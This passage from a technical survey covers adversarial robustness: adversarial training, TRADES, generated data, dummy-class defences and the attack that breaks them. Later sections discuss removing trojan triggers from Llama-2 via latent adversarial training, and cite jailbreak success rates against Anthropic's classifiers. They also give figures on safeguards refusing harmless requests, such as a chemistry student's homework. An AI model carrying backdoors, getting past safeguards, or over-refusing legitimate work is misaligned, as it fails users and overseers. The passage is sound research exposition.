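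Varied training images can add to the benefit of adversarial training. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which mixes other patterns into the training images, to ℓ∞ training at 4/255. This raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### When robustness carries over

Dai and colleagues asked what property of a network would make robustness carry over to a stronger attacker. They split the network into a part h that turns an image into features and a part g that turns the features into an answer. An attacker who can barely move the features can barely change the answer. They call the largest movement, averaged over images, the variation:

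V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

Here N is any threat model. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of change in the answer, and the answer by at most σ per unit of change in the features, then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where L_S and L_T are the expected worst-case losses under the source and target threat models. The difficulty is that the defender does not know T and cannot measure V(h, T). The theory therefore needs an expansion function s, which limits the variation under T by the variation under S:

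V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

This function must shrink to zero as its input does. When such a function exists, reducing the variation under the known attack also tightens the bound for the unknown one. For example, if the features are weighted sums of pixel values, doubling an ℓ2 budget doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v. Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists for these linear features and attacks with different norm limits, provided the features are not vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others.

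Standard training generally has no such function. Because S(x) contains only x, the source variation is zero for every network, however fragile, so it carries no information about the variation under an attack.

Nobody has proved that the function exists for deep networks. Dai and colleagues measured the variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks and found that a linear function with a fairly small slope bounded the target variation in all of them. Their evidence covers only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and they acknowledge that the bound can be very loose.

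The theory suggests a penalty, which they add to the adversarial training loss:

worst-case loss + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

The training attack now also searches for the two permitted versions of an image whose features differ most, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. In the last four columns, the attacker may also use the training attack.

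| Training attack | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Training attack only | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Warping | Any attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

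The penalty helped most against warping, although the theorem about linear features does not cover warping. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by about ten points with ℓ∞ training but only three with ℓ2 training, while the gains in the last column were similar. The warping figures are less certain than the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures because they come from a single attack rather than AutoAttack.

### Distances closer to human vision

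Laidlaw and colleagues tried to choose a source threat model broad enough to contain most attacks that a person would not notice. They measured the difference between two images with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal values of a neural network. If φ(x) is the list of those values for an image x, suitably rescaled, the distance is

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

In a test of the LPIPS distance, people saw a clean image and an attacked one for a second each and judged whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. Pixel distances are harder to use because equally visible changes can have very different ℓ∞ or ℓ2 sizes. A limit on pixel distance loose enough to include warping would also allow enormous changes of other kinds.

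Perceptual adversarial training uses the same min-max objective as ordinary adversarial training, but limits the attacker by d(x, x′) ≤ ε. One version computes the distance with the network in training, and the other with AlexNet. On CIFAR-10 their clean accuracy was 82.4% and 71.6%, and they withstood all four attacks in the first table on 21.9% and 27.8% of images. They never trained on any of the four, and training took a quarter as long as training on all of them. (DiffPure's first results on three of these attacks were higher still, but stronger attacks have since lowered its ℓ∞ figure considerably.)

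This broader robustness came with lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, about 30% compared with 49.0% after ℓ∞ training. The networks were also weak against the threat model they were trained on. A full-strength perceptual attack reduced accuracy to 2.1% for the first version and 9.8% for the AlexNet version, which was trained with twice the distance allowed in the test. This may be partly because training used a faster, cruder version of the attack.

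Dai and colleagues improved the AlexNet version by adding their penalty. At half the original training distance, the network had 85.1% clean accuracy, withstood all four attacks on 24.9% of images, and kept 29.7% accuracy under the perceptual attack. Without the penalty, the same distance gave 86.6%, 2.1% and 2.2%. The network with the penalty thus kept most of the original AlexNet version's robustness across attacks, and its clean accuracy was 13.5 points higher.

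### Low confidence away from clean data

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label confidently everywhere within the budget, but does not constrain its predictions beyond it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that this is why robustness ends so abruptly. A network cannot sensibly remain confident that an image shows a cat however far the image is from the original, but it can remain uncertain. They therefore train the network to become less confident as an attacked image moves away from the clean one, and reject images that receive low confidence.

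Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack searches within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, for the change δ that makes the network most confident in a wrong label. The target for that image is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · 1/K, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)¹⁰

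If the change uses a tenth of the budget, λ is about 0.35, and the target for the correct class on CIFAR-10 is about 41%. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001, so the target is almost exactly 10% for every class.

The rejection threshold is set using only clean images and rejects at most 1% of those the network classifies correctly. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. In every row except the first, all three networks may reject images, and the figures count only misclassified images that the network does not reject.

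| Test | Standard training | Adversarial training, half clean images | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no rejection | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Clean images | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 100.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2.0 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| A few pixels, changed freely | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

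Clean accuracy without rejection was 89.9%, only 1.8 points below standard training. The network no longer has to be confident throughout the box around each image, which leaves it freer to fit the clean images. It did slightly worse than an adversarially trained network against the attack used to train both, and hardly better against a larger ℓ∞ attack, but far better against the other kinds of attack.

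Stutz and colleagues tested their network with several attacks that maximised confidence in a wrong label, using up to 50 restarts. On SVHN, the most successful single run produced an error rate of 23.6%, while taking the worst result for each image across all runs gave 39.1%. For adversarial training, the two rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap for their network as a sign that it is harder to attack. The gap could also mean that the attacks had not yet found the worst changes to the images, in which case the true error rates are higher.

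The ℓ2 result is still plausible. By Tramèr's theorem about detectors, an error rate of 52.2% at a distance of 2.0 implies that a slow classifier exists with somewhat less than 48% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.0. Laidlaw and colleagues' ℓ2-trained network reached 47.8% at that distance, so the result does not require a breakthrough in classification.

### Perturbing internal activations

Choosing a training attack is harder for language models. Text consists of separate words and word fragments, so an attacker cannot move an input by a small amount along a gradient, and harmful requests can take countless forms. Latent adversarial training avoids searching for adversarial inputs by perturbing the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next.

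Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into early layers f and later layers g, and train on

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ )

Any unknown attack must act through the network's activations, so a network trained to withstand changes to them may also withstand attacks that were not used in training. But some of the perturbed activations could not come from any possible input, so the method may also prepare the network for attacks that cannot occur.

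In their language experiments, Casper and colleagues used Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model by current standards. They first trained it on desirable and undesirable replies, and on eight trojans, which are keywords that trigger a nonsense reply. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable replies alone while perturbing the fourth of its 32 layers. For comparison, they also perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words.

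The model's loss on desirable replies it had not seen served as the measure of the effect on ordinary use. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful replies, latent training gave a better trade-off than perturbing the embeddings, because it made the model less likely to produce the harmful text for a similar loss on harmless text. On a second dataset, from Anthropic, the losses on good and bad replies rose and fell together, so neither method had a clear advantage. Latent training was better at removing the trojans on Anthropic's data but worse on BeaverTails, and some settings of both methods strengthened the trojans.

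The loss on desirable replies shows only whether the model still assigns high probability to acceptable text, not how well it answers questions or solves problems. Casper and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In a separate test with a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training improved the overall trade-off between clean and adversarial text by only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings did.

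The gains were much larger for images. Casper and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier for one further pass through the data and tested it on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection. All the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy came from latent training. Most versions trained on ordinary pixel attacks became less robust to the 18 attacks, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training usually helps. The short training run may explain the difference.

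The method is sensitive to which layer it perturbs, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. They chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across several candidates. A defender with no examples of future attacks would have to choose the layer without knowing the robust performance.

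## How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs, and what reduces it

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but leave out the clean accuracy of a comparable standard model. A reader told that a robust network labels 84% of clean images correctly can't tell whether making it robust lowered that accuracy by 2 points or 12. Bunzel built VanillaBench to make this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench, in four categories of dataset and attack.

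### The choice of standard model

Bunzel compared each robust model with the best standard model on a public leaderboard, the median standard model on that leaderboard, and a standard network of the same design. Where nobody had published a standard result for the same design, Bunzel used a similar design. The last four columns of the table give the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, with the number of exact matches in brackets.

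| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best | Against the median | Against the same or a similar design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
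| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

The choice of standard model for comparison matters most on ImageNet, where the best one reaches 91.0% clean accuracy and the median one 82.6%. Robust models lose nearly twice as much accuracy when compared with the best as with the median. The best standard model is the right reference for someone who could deploy any model and wants to know how much accuracy they would give up for robustness. A standard model of matched design is a better reference for measuring the effect of adversarial training itself. Compared with such models, robust models lose 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, or 4.0 to 14.0 where the match is exact.

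Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate. For CIFAR-10, Bunzel compares robust WideResNet-70-16 networks with a standard WideResNet-40-8, whose clean accuracy is 95.34%. A standard version of the larger network would probably do better, so the true loss may be greater than the table shows.

The 17.5-point average for CIFAR-100 has a more serious problem and is probably too high. Bunzel lists the top CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its matched reference. That implies a reference of 95.34%, which is exactly the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the 95.34% looks like a CIFAR-10 result used by mistake. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is more believable, although it comes from only ten models.

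All the ImageNet matches are exact, but the standard networks used their original training recipes instead of newer, improved ones. This makes their clean accuracy easier to beat, and one robust model beats it by 0.39 points.

The catalogue includes no models from after 2024. Some figure captions contradict the tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.5%. The tables are more reliable because they are consistent with RobustBench's published results.

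The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. But even the ten most robust models in each category remain below the best standard model, by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

Some of the loss is a matter of choice, because a designer can give more or less weight to clean accuracy during training. TRADES, the method with a penalty on changes in the network's output, makes that choice explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

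robust error = clean error + boundary error

The clean error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary, so it equals the gap under attack. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 model has a clean error of 6.3% and a boundary error of at least 20.0%, which add up to a robust error of at least 26.3%.

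TRADES has one term in its loss for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image with its label y. The second measures how far an attacker can push the probabilities from their values on the clean image, so it is large if an attack can change the predicted label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much stability matters relative to clean accuracy.

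Mądry and colleagues' method instead computes the loss only on attacked images, against the original label, so it has no such weight to adjust. The second term of TRADES needs no label, which later made it useful for unlabelled images.

The training attack uses PGD to maximise the second term. It has to start from a slightly perturbed copy of the image, because the term's gradient is zero when the copy and the original are identical.

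Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked them with 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255. The table shows five of the ten.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8 |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1 |

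As β grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by about 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by more than 5. On the MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, varying β over the same range changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is much easier.

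In the same paper, a standard WideResNet-34-10 reached 95.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The same network trained with TRADES reached 88.6% with the weight β set to 1 and 84.9% with β = 6, which is 6.7 and 10.4 points lower. In return, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 49.1% with β = 1 and 56.6% with β = 6.

A method that raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy may therefore achieve no more than a smaller β would. A remedy has to improve one without a comparable loss of the other. AutoAttack is usually a fair test of remedies that change only the training, but remedies that change how the model computes its output need an adaptive attack.

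### Unlabelled and generated images

More training images are the most reliable remedy so far. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that these images need no human labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

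The method works because standard networks, though fragile under attack, can label clean images accurately, and the unlabelled images are clean. In Schmidt and colleagues' simplified setting, for instance, one example was enough for clean accuracy but robustness took about ten. A classifier trained on the first example can label the other nine. Carmon and colleagues proved that this approach works generally in that setting. The number of inputs required grows at the same rate as before, though with a larger constant, and almost none of them need human labels. Irrelevant inputs make the method less efficient, but it still works.

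An adversarially trained network that used CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a collection of tiny web images reached 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. A standard network trained on the same enlarged dataset had 96.4% clean accuracy, still 6.7 points higher than the adversarially trained network, but 0% accuracy under attack.

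The attacks were PGD and an earlier method by Carlini and Wagner, since AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the robust accuracy figures are probably a few points too high. That overestimate is too small to explain the improvement. Carmon and colleagues also used SVHN, which has labels for 531,000 extra images, to check how much the missing labels mattered. Using the true labels instead of the network's guesses added at most one point of robust accuracy.

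Suitable unlabelled images are not always available, so later researchers generated them. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the earlier diffusion model with a newer one and changed almost nothing else in the procedure. The two models' images look the same to a person, but the newer model scores better on a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones.

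The table shows results for WideResNet-70-16 networks on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Training lengths differ between rows, so comparing rows does not isolate the effect of the images.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% | 28.2 |
| 100 million, older generator (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% | 22.6 |
| 1 million, newer generator | 92.0% | 65.5% | 26.4 |
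| 5 million, newer generator | 92.6% | 67.9% | 24.7 |
| 50 million, newer generator | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 |

Training on one million of the better generated images gave about the same robust accuracy as training on 100 million of the older ones, and over three points more clean accuracy. Using fifty million of the better images raised both accuracies by about 4.5 points over the older record. The gap between clean and robust accuracy was 22.6 points for both the fifty-million-image network and the older record holder, compared with 28.2 points without generated images. Generated data has therefore narrowed the gap as well as reducing the loss of clean accuracy.

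The gain on CIFAR-100 was larger. A network of the same design went from 60.9% clean and 30.0% robust accuracy without generated images to 75.2% and 42.7% with them. Each pass through the data took no longer than before, because Wang and colleagues kept each pass at 50,000 images, most of them generated. But the best results needed up to 2,400 passes, plus the computation to generate the images.

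A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can still help adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It cannot add facts about the world, but it supplies plausible images between and around the real ones, and adversarial training needs many more of these than standard training does. A generator trained on more data helps further. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, a smaller network had 51.6% clean and 21.6% robust accuracy without generated images. A million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised these to 53.6% and 23.4%. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet, they were 65.2% and 31.3%.

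### Changing what the network has to learn

Ordinary adversarial training requires an image and its attacked copy to have the same label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that this is too strict. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four methods and found that most attacked images fooled either all four or none, with up to 40% fooling all four. They took this as a sign that the shared training target was at fault.

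The proposed remedy, DUCAT, gives every class a second, "dummy" version. A network for ten classes then has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". For a clean image of a cat, the training target puts most of the weight on "cat" and some on "dummy cat". For an attacked image, it puts most on "dummy cat" and some on "cat". At test time, either answer counts as "cat", so the network can treat clean and attacked images differently without making a mistake.

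Wang and colleagues reported that adding dummy classes to PGD training raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%. But one of their experiments gave some reason for caution. When they assigned clean and attacked images entirely to separate outputs, accuracy was very high under the attack used in training but fell sharply under AutoAttack. They attributed this to the all-or-nothing targets and used mixed ones instead.

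AutoAttack was still the wrong test. It lowers the score for "cat" until some other output is higher, and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", which the defence then converts back to "cat". Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that avoids this trap. It succeeds only when a third output beats both, so it pushes both scores down at once by raising

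a · L(z, "cat") + (1 − a) · L(z, "dummy cat")

where z is the network's list of scores, rescaled to keep the gradients accurate. The weight a is close to 1 when "cat" has the higher score of the two and close to 0 when "dummy cat" does, so the attack concentrates on whichever is currently protecting the image. It changes smoothly between these extremes, which worked better than an abrupt switch.

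The table compares networks with and without dummy classes at 8/255. MART and Consistency-AT are two other forms of adversarial training.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy without (AutoAttack) | With (AutoAttack) | With (DAWA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.9% → 88.8% | 46.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.9% → 80.7% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
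| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 83.4% → 89.5% | 47.7% | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 56.6% → 70.7% | 25.0% | 25.2% | 10.6% |

In every row, dummy classes made the network less robust. They do raise clean accuracy, but a smaller β in TRADES gives a better trade-off. With β = 0.2, a ResNet-18 had 89.6% clean and 37.7% robust accuracy, both higher than the 88.8% and 29.5% in the first row. The TRADES robust accuracy was measured with a weaker attack, but AutoAttack would have to lower it by more than eight points to reverse the comparison. Yu and colleagues needed only three attack steps to lower robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

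A more modest change to the targets has held up so far, partly because it leaves an ordinary network at test time. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a change of 0.8/255 could flip their predicted labels. Weakening or removing the training attack on these images barely affected the network's final robustness, while doing the same for the other images greatly reduced it. Attacking the boundary images at full strength seemed to complicate the boundary for no benefit, although a weak attack gave better clean accuracy than no attack.

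The method therefore uses a weaker attack on the boundary images. It also makes two varied copies of an image, attacks both, and blends the results. A consistency penalty applies when the network's output for this blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This encourages the network's internal representation to change gradually as the input changes, as long as the label stays correct.

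With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.7% to 47.9%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy stayed at about 87.5% and robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 51.8%. Robustness gains were smaller under AutoAttack than under the two weaker attacks tested, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The results were averaged over three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the ResNet-18 result. The gains in both accuracies are small, and they recover little of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

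### Borrowing accuracy from a standard model

If standard models are accurate and robust models are stable, a system could use both. Bai (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mixes their output probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_standard(x) + α · p_robust(x)

An attacker can make the standard model completely confident in a wrong label, so the robust model must have more than half of the weight. Suppose the robust model's weight, α, is 0.8. The standard model can then add at most 0.2 to a wrong label's probability in the mixture. The mixture still gives the right answer if, for every perturbation within the budget, the robust model's probability for the correct label is higher than for any other label by more than 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points.

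On clean images, the standard model helps when the robust one has low confidence. For example, the mixture might weight the standard model at 0.2 and the robust one at 0.8. If the robust model gives a wrong label 15 percentage points more probability than the right one, and the standard model gives the right label a probability of 1, the right label leads in the mixture by 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.08. The method depends on the robust model being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If it made high-confidence mistakes on clean images, the standard model could not correct them. If its confidence were often low under attack, the standard model would override some of its correct answers.

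In the adaptive version, another network chooses α for each image. *MixedNUTS* (2024) drops that network and instead transforms the robust model's scores to widen the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers. It searches over a few settings instead of training.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the version with the extra network and *MixedNUTS* both have 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 68.1% and 69.7% respectively. The benefit is easier to see on CIFAR-100, where Wang and colleagues' network trained on generated images has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy on its own. The adaptive mixture reaches 85.2% and 38.7%, and *MixedNUTS* reaches 83.1% and 41.8%. *MixedNUTS* thus gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, a far better trade than any in the TRADES table.

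Both methods change how the model arrives at its answer, so they need to be tested with adaptive attacks. Bai used adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack, and the *MixedNUTS* tests also included attacks designed for the mixture. This makes their robust accuracy more credible than DUCAT's was before DAWA. However, the CIFAR-10 mixture in *MixedNUTS* has about 500 million parameters, which makes it less practical. Its standard half was also pretrained on a large outside dataset, so part of the mixture's clean accuracy comes from extra data and size.

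A standard model can also guide the training of a robust one and then be discarded. In distillation, the network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" model as well as the correct labels. *Robust Alignment* lists results for a 2021 method that uses one standard and one adversarially trained teacher. Compared with PGD training with averaged parameters and no teacher, the method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 84.1% and lowered robust accuracy only from 49.9% to 49.8%.

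Another option is to start from a standard model and change as little of it as possible. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took a network pretrained on clean ImageNet images and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10. They found that 5% of its parameters received 68% of the total gradient. Their method identifies these parameters in one preliminary pass and trains only those.

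Under all four attacks tested, including AutoAttack, this gave the pretrained network ViT-B higher robust accuracy than training every parameter did. Compared with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, it raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.8 points. The result is an ordinary network, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test.

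Their claim that robustness is stored in a small part of the network is less well supported. Setting the selected 5% of parameters to zero in a trained network lowered robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so those parameters evidently matter for recognising clean images too.

### When attacked images raise clean accuracy

Training on attacked images can even make a network more accurate on clean ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) achieved this in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* with a method called AdvProp, which depends on a detail of how image networks process data.

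Many such networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, each layer takes each internal value, subtracts its average over the current batch of images, and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of both statistics for use at test time. Attacked images produce different internal values from clean ones. If a value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked images, training on equal numbers of each gives a running average of about 1, which is wrong for both.

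AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers and shares all its other parameters. A training step works as follows:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, with the network using its second set of layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images through the first set and on the attacked images through the second.
3. Adjust the shared parameters to lower the sum of the two losses.

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that the second set of statistics is no longer needed at test time. The network processes every input using only the statistics from clean images, but its shared parameters have also learned from the attacked images.

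On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading network of the time, by 0.7 points. It also raised the network's accuracy by 6.5 points on a set of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, and by 7.0 points on a set of unusually difficult photographs. Xie and colleagues found that larger networks benefited more. A larger EfficientNet trained with AdvProp reached 85.5% on ImageNet without extra data, beating a network that had over nine times as many parameters and had trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

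AdvProp is not a defence, because it doesn't try to keep the deployed network's answers stable under attack. But it rules out one simple explanation for the loss of clean accuracy, that learning from attacked images is harmful in itself. Clean accuracy falls when the network has to use the same statistics and decision rule for clean and attacked images. AdvProp is slow to train, since each attack takes several passes through the network. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reduces this computation, after finding that simply shortening the original training severely lowers accuracy.

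### Harmless requests that language models refuse

For a language model's safeguards, clean inputs are harmless requests, and clean accuracy falls when the safeguards block them. A safeguard trained on many attack prompts may react to a request's subject or wording instead of its purpose, and so block a chemistry student's homework question.

Anthropic has measured this loss of clean accuracy in classifiers that screen requests to its Claude models and the replies. It trains them on synthetic examples, including harmful requests rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks and harmless requests that help limit mistaken refusals. An early version held up well against human attackers but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals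 in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for a later system that needs much less computation. These rates are far below the losses of clean accuracy in image classification, but the two are hard to compare. Most requests to a chatbot have nothing to do with the dangerous subjects the classifiers screen for, whereas a CIFAR-10 model must choose among ten classes for every image. The refusal rate could also be much higher than average among chemists and biologists, whose legitimate questions most resemble the harmful ones.

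## Whether the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable

The most robust image classifiers still label fewer clean images correctly than the best standard ones. Better methods may eventually close this gap, or the task itself may make it unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. Since then, researchers have mostly disagreed about whether classifying photographs resembles that task.

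### One strong feature and many weak ones

Every input in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is strong. It equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all 3,072 has a standard deviation of 0.018, a third the size of its mean, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, whose sign matches the label 95% of the time.

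An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or about 0.11, has far too little room to reverse the strong feature, but can subtract 2η from every weak feature of a positive input. This moves the weak features' mean from +η to −η. They then look exactly like those of a negative input, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.1% of the time.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Say that the weak features point to a label when they follow that label's distribution. For any classifier, let s be the probability that it follows the strong feature when the weak ones point the other way, and let v be the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. On clean inputs the weak features always point to the correct label, so

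clean error = p · v + (1 − p) · s

Under the attack they always point to the wrong label, so

accuracy under this attack = p · s + (1 − p) · v

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p · s plus a multiple of v. That multiple is at least 1 − p whenever p is at least one half, so

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

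The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier must predict against it in at least four-fifths of those cases to reach 99% clean accuracy. In the other 95% of inputs, the attacker makes the other features disagree with the strong feature, and the classifier cannot distinguish these inputs from the ones where the strong feature is wrong.

A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers a soft-margin support vector machine trained on this task. This is a linear classifier whose training penalises every input that scores below a set margin. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a weight vector of length 1, η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Standard training then gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. The strong feature is wrong at least 2.5% of the time, while the weak ones together almost never are, so training gives the weak ones enough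 weight to decide the answer. In adversarial training, the attack makes the weak features favour the wrong label, so any weight on them raises the loss. The classifier therefore uses only the strong feature, and its clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

### Fragile features in photographs

The proof matters for photographs only if they contain features like the weak ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

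E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if its average agreement with the label becomes negative when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.

To test whether such features help on real images, they built a new training set from an ordinary one:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new label for it, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly, until a standard network labels it "cat".
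3. Add the altered image to the new training set with the label "cat".

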